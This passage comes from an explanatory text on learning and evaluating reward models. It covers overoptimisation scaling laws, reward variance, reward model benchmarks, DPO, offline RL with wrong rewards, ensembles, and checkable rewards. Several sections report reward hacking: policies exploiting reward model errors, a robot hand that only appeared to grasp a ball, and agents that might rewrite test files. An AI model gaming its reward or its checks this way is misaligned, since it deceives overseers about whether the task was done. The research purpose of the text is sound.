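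The trained robot spun so fast that a small reward per unit of speed added up to a large one. Someone inspecting the learned reward might have dismissed the effect of speed as too small to matter. Tien and colleagues could see that it mattered because they also plotted the range of each input in the trained robot's behaviour, and this data is only available after training.

Inspecting a learned reward can still suggest ways to fix it. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose main problem involved a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

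Missing inputs can be just as harmful. When the feeding reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4% instead of 97%. Only the reward model needed this information, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it. A developer can look for such gaps before collecting any data by asking what people will base their answers on and whether the reward model's inputs include it.

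Another check is to change something that shouldn't affect the reward and see whether it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this for models that score a robot's trajectory against a written instruction, by rewording the instruction. Models whose scores were less stable also chose the better of two trajectories less often (the correlation between instability and accuracy was −0.89). This test is easy to run because it needs no correct answers, but it can't show that a reward is right, since a model that gave every trajectory the same score would pass.

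### Training a fresh policy

The most informative check is to train a new policy on the finished reward and judge its behaviour. The policy has to be new because one that learned alongside the reward can perform much better than one trained afterwards, as it did for Finn and colleagues' pouring robot.

If a policy trained on a learned reward does badly, either the reward is wrong or the training failed. Tien and colleagues distinguished these by scoring two policies with the learned reward. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124, although the second fed people far more reliably. The training had therefore succeeded, and the learned reward was wrong. If the better policy had scored higher, that would have meant the training had failed. A developer who doesn't know the true reward could instead compare the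 policy's score with that of a good demonstration.

A learned reward is hard to judge from the good performance of a policy trained on it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, which a learner can use to choose its next question. On 12 offline control tasks with 60 questions each, the methods differed clearly in the likelihood they gave to held-out answers, and the paper's own method did best overall. But the policies trained on the learned rewards all performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly below policies trained on the true reward.

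Even the less accurate rewards may have been good enough, or the test may not have been sensitive to the reward. The tasks come from D4RL, the collection in which Shin and colleagues found that agents often do well with meaningless rewards. Zhou and Biyik therefore trained policies with a reward of zero everywhere, which gave a lower bound on performance on most tasks. So the reward did matter, but an average over 12 tasks can hide differences between rewards if an agent can succeed on some of them by copying the logged behaviour. Comparisons between rewards are more informative on tasks where zero reward clearly fails.

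A computer supplied the answers in the main experiments. When a crowd of people supplied them instead, none of the five methods predicted held-out answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the people had different preferences.

If the reward will be used in a changed environment, the new policy should train there too, because harm from a shaped reward may appear only after the change. Some developers can't run this check. A hospital, for example, can't let an untested policy treat patients, and a simulator built from its log is least reliable for treatments that rarely appear in the log.

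### Why an accurate reward can be a poor teacher

A reward can rank every answer correctly and still be difficult to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this with reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs among the answers a policy is likely to give. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all the likely answers get nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

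Suppose an agent at J goes left or right about half the time each and almost never goes across. Two reward models give scores between −1 and 1:

| | Left | Right | Across | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Second model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

The first model is perfectly accurate, but it uses nearly its whole range to separate "across" from the two trips the agent actually takes. At the start of training, the second model pushes the agent towards the left door 200 times as strongly as the first does. The second model's mistake about "across" does little harm because the agent almost never goes there and the left trip still has the highest score.

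Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times as long. The result holds for the true reward as well as the learned one.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale so that differences in variance would not just reflect different units. The sixth model was 100% accurate, while the other five were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. Even so, the true reward rose significantly more slowly when the policy was trained on the sixth. For the first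 couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could start to fall.

After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a combined measure of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a few rewards, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule. High variance alone isn't sufficient. In a second experiment, training on the published reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

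Reward variance is easy to measure by sampling answers from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. It has to be measured again for each policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers but nearly equal scores to another's.

Accuracy matters more when the reward isn't used for training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers and the reward model selects one. Only the ranking affects this choice, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

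### Benchmarks for language models

Many developers use a published reward model instead of training their own, and choose it by its score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, present one with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that earlier tests hadn't used. For most prompts, the reward model has to give one good answer a higher score than three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. The best model at publication averaged 84.1%:

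| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Whether to refuse or help | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on topic | 98.4% |
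| Ties | 102 | That several answers are equally right | 81.2% |

The last domain uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer and gives the correct colours similar scores. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" would train a language model to always say red.

Malik and colleagues also tested how well the benchmark predicts results in use. For best-of-N sampling with 16 answers, the scores of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with performance on other tasks. The relationship was much weaker when they used reinforcement learning to train policies on 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores tended to give worse policies, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models barely improved the policy because they started from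 a different base model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model.

Other groups have had similar trouble with the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores were associated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher score didn't always lead to a better policy, and that how easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

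RM-Bench, which *RightDiff* (2026) uses alongside the original RewardBench, tests for this kind of weakness directly by checking whether a reward model prefers substance to style. In its hard version, the worse answer looks more polished. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for many models, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which scores 88.9% on the easy version and 42.1% on the hard one. The hard score is worse than guessing, although the same model scored 75.3% on RewardBench 2. A newer model from the same developer, trained on 40 million comparisons, scores 97.6% and 93.5%, so RM-Bench no longer leaves much room for improvement.

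Newer benchmarks cover more specialised judgements. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests 19 models on ranking long research reports, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* predicted the order of policies after reinforcement learning better than two alternatives did, but the rank correlation was only 0.37.

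Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so a developer can check the reasons as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, by using each to train the same language model. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer watching only the reward curve would have missed the collapse.

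A reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In one illustration, a user's presentation has gone badly and the model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives the bulleted list as its reason. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the reason matched too. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 with performance after training, compared with 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

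The stricter score looks promising, but the correlations come from a few reward models, several of which Lai and colleagues trained themselves. The language model Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched. It had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons of any model in the study, 1.7%, perhaps partly because it was judging its own output.

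## How much does an error in the learned reward harm the resulting behaviour?

A reward model that misjudges a few answers in a hundred would do little harm if the policy chose its answers at random, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a more thorough search finds more of both.

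Best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks one of n answers, is the simplest case. Suppose the true quality of the answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. For a random answer, the error averages zero. For the selected answer it doesn't:

| Answers to choose from | Average learned score | Average true quality | Average error |
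|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. On average, the share of the selected score that reflects true quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error),

which is one half here. A perfect reward model would find an answer worth 2.51 among 100, so the error costs 0.74. It also misleads a developer who believes the learned score of 3.55. But with errors of this kind, a longer search still finds better answers.

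### When more training makes the policy worse

True quality can fall if the largest errors are on rare answers. The reward model that overrated "across" in the two-corridor problem is an example. It scores the left and right trips correctly, at 2 and 1, but gives "across" 3 instead of −10. Suppose RLHF trains an agent that starts by going left and right equally often and across once in 1,000 trips. The best policy for each λ, the price of KL divergence from the start, is:

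| λ | Share of trips across | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.90 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 5.1% | 2.02 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 22.8% | 2.22 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.98 | −9.73 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces right trips with left ones, which is a real improvement. With a weaker penalty, the agent goes across so often that the true return collapses, which is called overoptimisation. The learned return rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that number would choose the worst policy.

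Gao and colleagues relate both examples to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Random errors alone can't explain a fall in true quality, at least if the errors are small or normally distributed. The researchers expect such falls to come mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as unusually long ones.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and others that a non-trivial learned reward rules this out only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The reward model above gets only one of the three trips wrong, and whether that error matters depends on how far training moves the policy.

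### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation on real preferences would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

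The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives 5.9. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

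Larger proxies did better. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size but β was smaller for larger proxies, so increasing the size mainly delayed and softened the fall. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, every proxy was little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought an improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

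The larger of two policies did not find the proxy's mistakes much sooner. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is weak evidence about today's models, because it comes from only two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which their policies could not do.

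The experiment also leaves out errors by the people who supply the comparisons. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. A proxy that matched the human judgements perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

The same pattern appears in ordinary training runs. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes runs that look healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare words repeated because the reward model happens to score them highly.

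### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. For M comparisons and a policy whose divergence from the start is at most K, they prove that

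average gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The bound combines two limits. A policy that is initially independent of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K) by moving a divergence of K. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even with the exact reward of each relevant answer, a learner could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of N normally distributed values is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average.

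The theorem suggests letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K wastes data, and increasing K beyond this adds risk without benefit. If p is 1, a thousandfold increase in comparisons, from 1,000 to a million, roughly doubles the useful divergence and raises the possible gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues prove that a learner can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when the comparisons are well chosen and the budget is large.

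The proofs use an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its average true reward given the data. The gain from optimising such a proxy levels off once the information in the data is used up, so the theorem alone doesn't predict a fall in true reward. Real proxies make larger mistakes, which is why the gain can turn into a loss.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, four formulas fitted the peak gold score as follows:

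| Peak gold score grows with | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over anything faster. They don't establish that the square root fits best, since for this proxy the difference between the top two rows was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, but the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

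These fits concern how high the gold score gets, not the divergence at which it peaks, so they support the rule for choosing K only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work. For now, the rule is a reasonable guide to how a budget should grow with more data, but a developer can't use it to choose the starting budget.

### Methods without a separate reward model

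DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO and two related methods. They tested seven strengths of the KL penalty and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

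For all three methods, the share of comparisons the policy won rose and then fell as it moved further from its starting point. With a weak penalty, the models performed best after seeing a quarter of the training data, then got worse through overoptimisation. The smallest model declined most. Identity preference optimisation, which aims for a fixed reward difference, led to less decline than DPO, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

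Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with the win rate in place of the gold score. An ordinary quadratic in d fitted about as well, which makes the formula's fit less impressive.

The cause is the weakness already described in the DPO loss, which depends only on how the compared answers' probabilities change relative to each other. If 73% of people prefer the left trip to the right, λ is 1 and the starting policy goes left and right equally often, these two policies fit the data equally well:

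| Left | Right | Across | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27% | 0% | 1.73 |
| 0.73% | 0.27% | 99% | −9.88 |

In RLHF, an unfamiliar answer at least has to get a high score from the reward model before training makes it more probable, whereas DPO can raise its probability without scoring it. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial problem with a single comparison, where all three methods they tested moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

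For DPO, two usual checks on the training data, the loss and how accurately the implied reward ranked the comparisons, had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries. Correcting for length changed how quality varied with divergence, but quality still fell, perhaps even more sharply.

### When a wrong reward does little harm

Offline agents sometimes do well with rewards that are completely wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents on logs of simulated robots. They kept the true rewards in some logs, and in others replaced every reward with zero, a random number or the true reward with its sign reversed. Some results for one pessimistic algorithm, ATAC, were:

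| Log | True reward | Zero | Random | Sign reversed | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium skill | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopping robot, varied skill | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| Running cheetah, medium and expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

In the first row, an agent rewarded for falling over and going backwards did better than one given the true reward. Imitation could explain the similar results that Shin and colleagues got on expert logs, but it can't fully explain these, because agents given the wrong rewards hopped much better than those trained by behaviour cloning.

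Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with narrow data. If an agent is pessimistic enough, no reward within the data makes up for leaving it, so the agent looks for behaviour that keeps it in familiar states for as long as possible. The recordings of the hopping robot stop when it falls, so falling takes the agent outside the data. The agent therefore learns to stay upright, and in these recordings the robots that stayed up longest also tended to travel furthest. Behaviour cloning copies one action at a time without looking ahead, so it also copies the actions that lead to falls.

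They prove a general version of this. If every policy that stays within the log in the long run is nearly optimal under the true reward, a sufficiently pessimistic agent does well with any reward in the class considered. Tasks with a goal often nearly meet this condition, because an agent that has reached the goal can stay there, while failed attempts run out of time. On 15 robot-arm tasks, ATAC with wrong rewards generally succeeded about as often as behaviour cloning, or more often.

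The condition fails when an agent can stay close to the logged data in many different ways. The varied hopping log, in the second row, comes from policies of very different skill, and the true reward made a large difference there. The cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so staying close to the logged data doesn't favour good running over bad. On the mixed cheetah log, wrong rewards gave worse results than behaviour cloning.

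In the two-corridor problem, suppose 73% of the logged trips go left, for a return of 2, and the rest go right, for a return of 1. An agent that copies the logged trips under a zero reward averages 1.73 out of a possible 2. If the reward's sign is reversed, an agent that keeps to the logged trips goes right and still gets 1. If the log also contained "across", the agent would choose it under the same reversed reward and get −10. More varied data can therefore increase both the benefit of a correct reward and the harm from a wrong one.

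The experiments make wrong rewards look somewhat safer than they are. For each log and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings, most of which controlled the degree of pessimism, and chose the best by its true score, which a developer without the true reward couldn't do. When they used wrong rewards, they also deleted the recorded falls from the hopping logs so that falling would count as leaving the data, and deciding what to delete takes some knowledge of the task. The deletion hurt some algorithms badly. On a walking task, CQL scored 81.4 with the original log and 2.0 with zero rewards, but it scored only 2.1 even with the true rewards once the falls were deleted.

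This kind of robustness also makes an agent hard to correct. If the people whose behaviour was logged treated some group unfairly, a pessimistic agent may keep doing so even after someone relabels the log with a better reward.

### Staying close to the start

The KL penalty in RLHF works similarly by keeping the policy near answers that the reward model was trained on. In the table of trips across, the true return is highest at a λ of about 0.6, but finding that value required knowing the true returns.

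Gao and colleagues tested the penalty and found that it improved the gold score no more than stopping training early would. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score when they were equally far from the starting policy. A stronger penalty made training settle sooner. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

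So how well a distance limit works depends on choosing the right place to stop. A developer can save the policy at several points during training and ask people to judge new answers from each, which costs far less than labelling a new training set. For DPO, controlling the penalty better seems to help somewhat. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the penalty's strength and reached a higher peak than ordinary DPO.

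### Ensembles

One can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and use their average score, or a lower score where they disagree. An answer that only one model overrates then loses its advantage. In the best-of-n example, averaging four models with independent errors cuts the variance of the error from 1 to 0.25, which raises the average value of the answer chosen from 100 candidates from 1.77 to 2.24.

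But models trained on the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes. All of them might overrate "across", for instance, because it never appears in that data. If half of the error variance is common to all four models, the chosen answer is worth only 1.97, and adding more models could not raise that above 2.05.

The published evidence is consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation. In one of these, Eisenstein and others concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

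### Fresh comparisons during training

New comparisons can correct the errors that the policy is currently exploiting. Once the agent in the two-corridor problem starts going across, people will see some of those trips. A person with β = 1 would almost always prefer the left trip to one with a return of −10, so a few answers would be enough to lower the score of "across".

Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. Adding up k copies of the curve, each over a distance of d/k, gives a gain of

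d(α − β log d + β log k).

The fresh comparisons add the term βd log k. At the distance where a single round would peak, one round gains βd, so four rounds would gain about 2.4 times as much. This optimistic calculation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for very many short rounds, because the curve is unreliable near the start. Fresh comparisons leave α unchanged, so they don't remove the loss from ordinary random errors.

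Experiments support collecting new judgements as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected every comparison before training, and Rafailov and colleagues cite several studies in which data from the current policy proved critical for language models. The new judgements still have to be right. More comparisons of the robot hand from the same misleading camera angle, for example, would have rewarded the trick again. Wang and colleagues also warn that repeated rounds can leave the policy and its evaluator with the same blind spots.

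### Checkable rewards

For some tasks, a developer can replace the learned reward with a program that checks the result, either by comparing the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution or by running a piece of code against a set of tests. In the two-corridor problem, a meter at the exit that recorded the actual payments would score "across" at −10, and no amount of optimisation would raise that score.

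Such checks avoid the errors of a model fitted to preferences, but they measure only part of what people want. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same reward for a valid derivation and for a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Training can then favour guessing where guessing is easier. Code can pass every test and still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover, and an agent with access to the test files may be able to rewrite them.

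A check is therefore most useful when passing it is nearly the same as doing the task and the agent can't alter the check. Few of the tasks that led researchers to infer rewards meet both conditions, so developers still have to learn a reward for the rest and limit how hard they optimise it.
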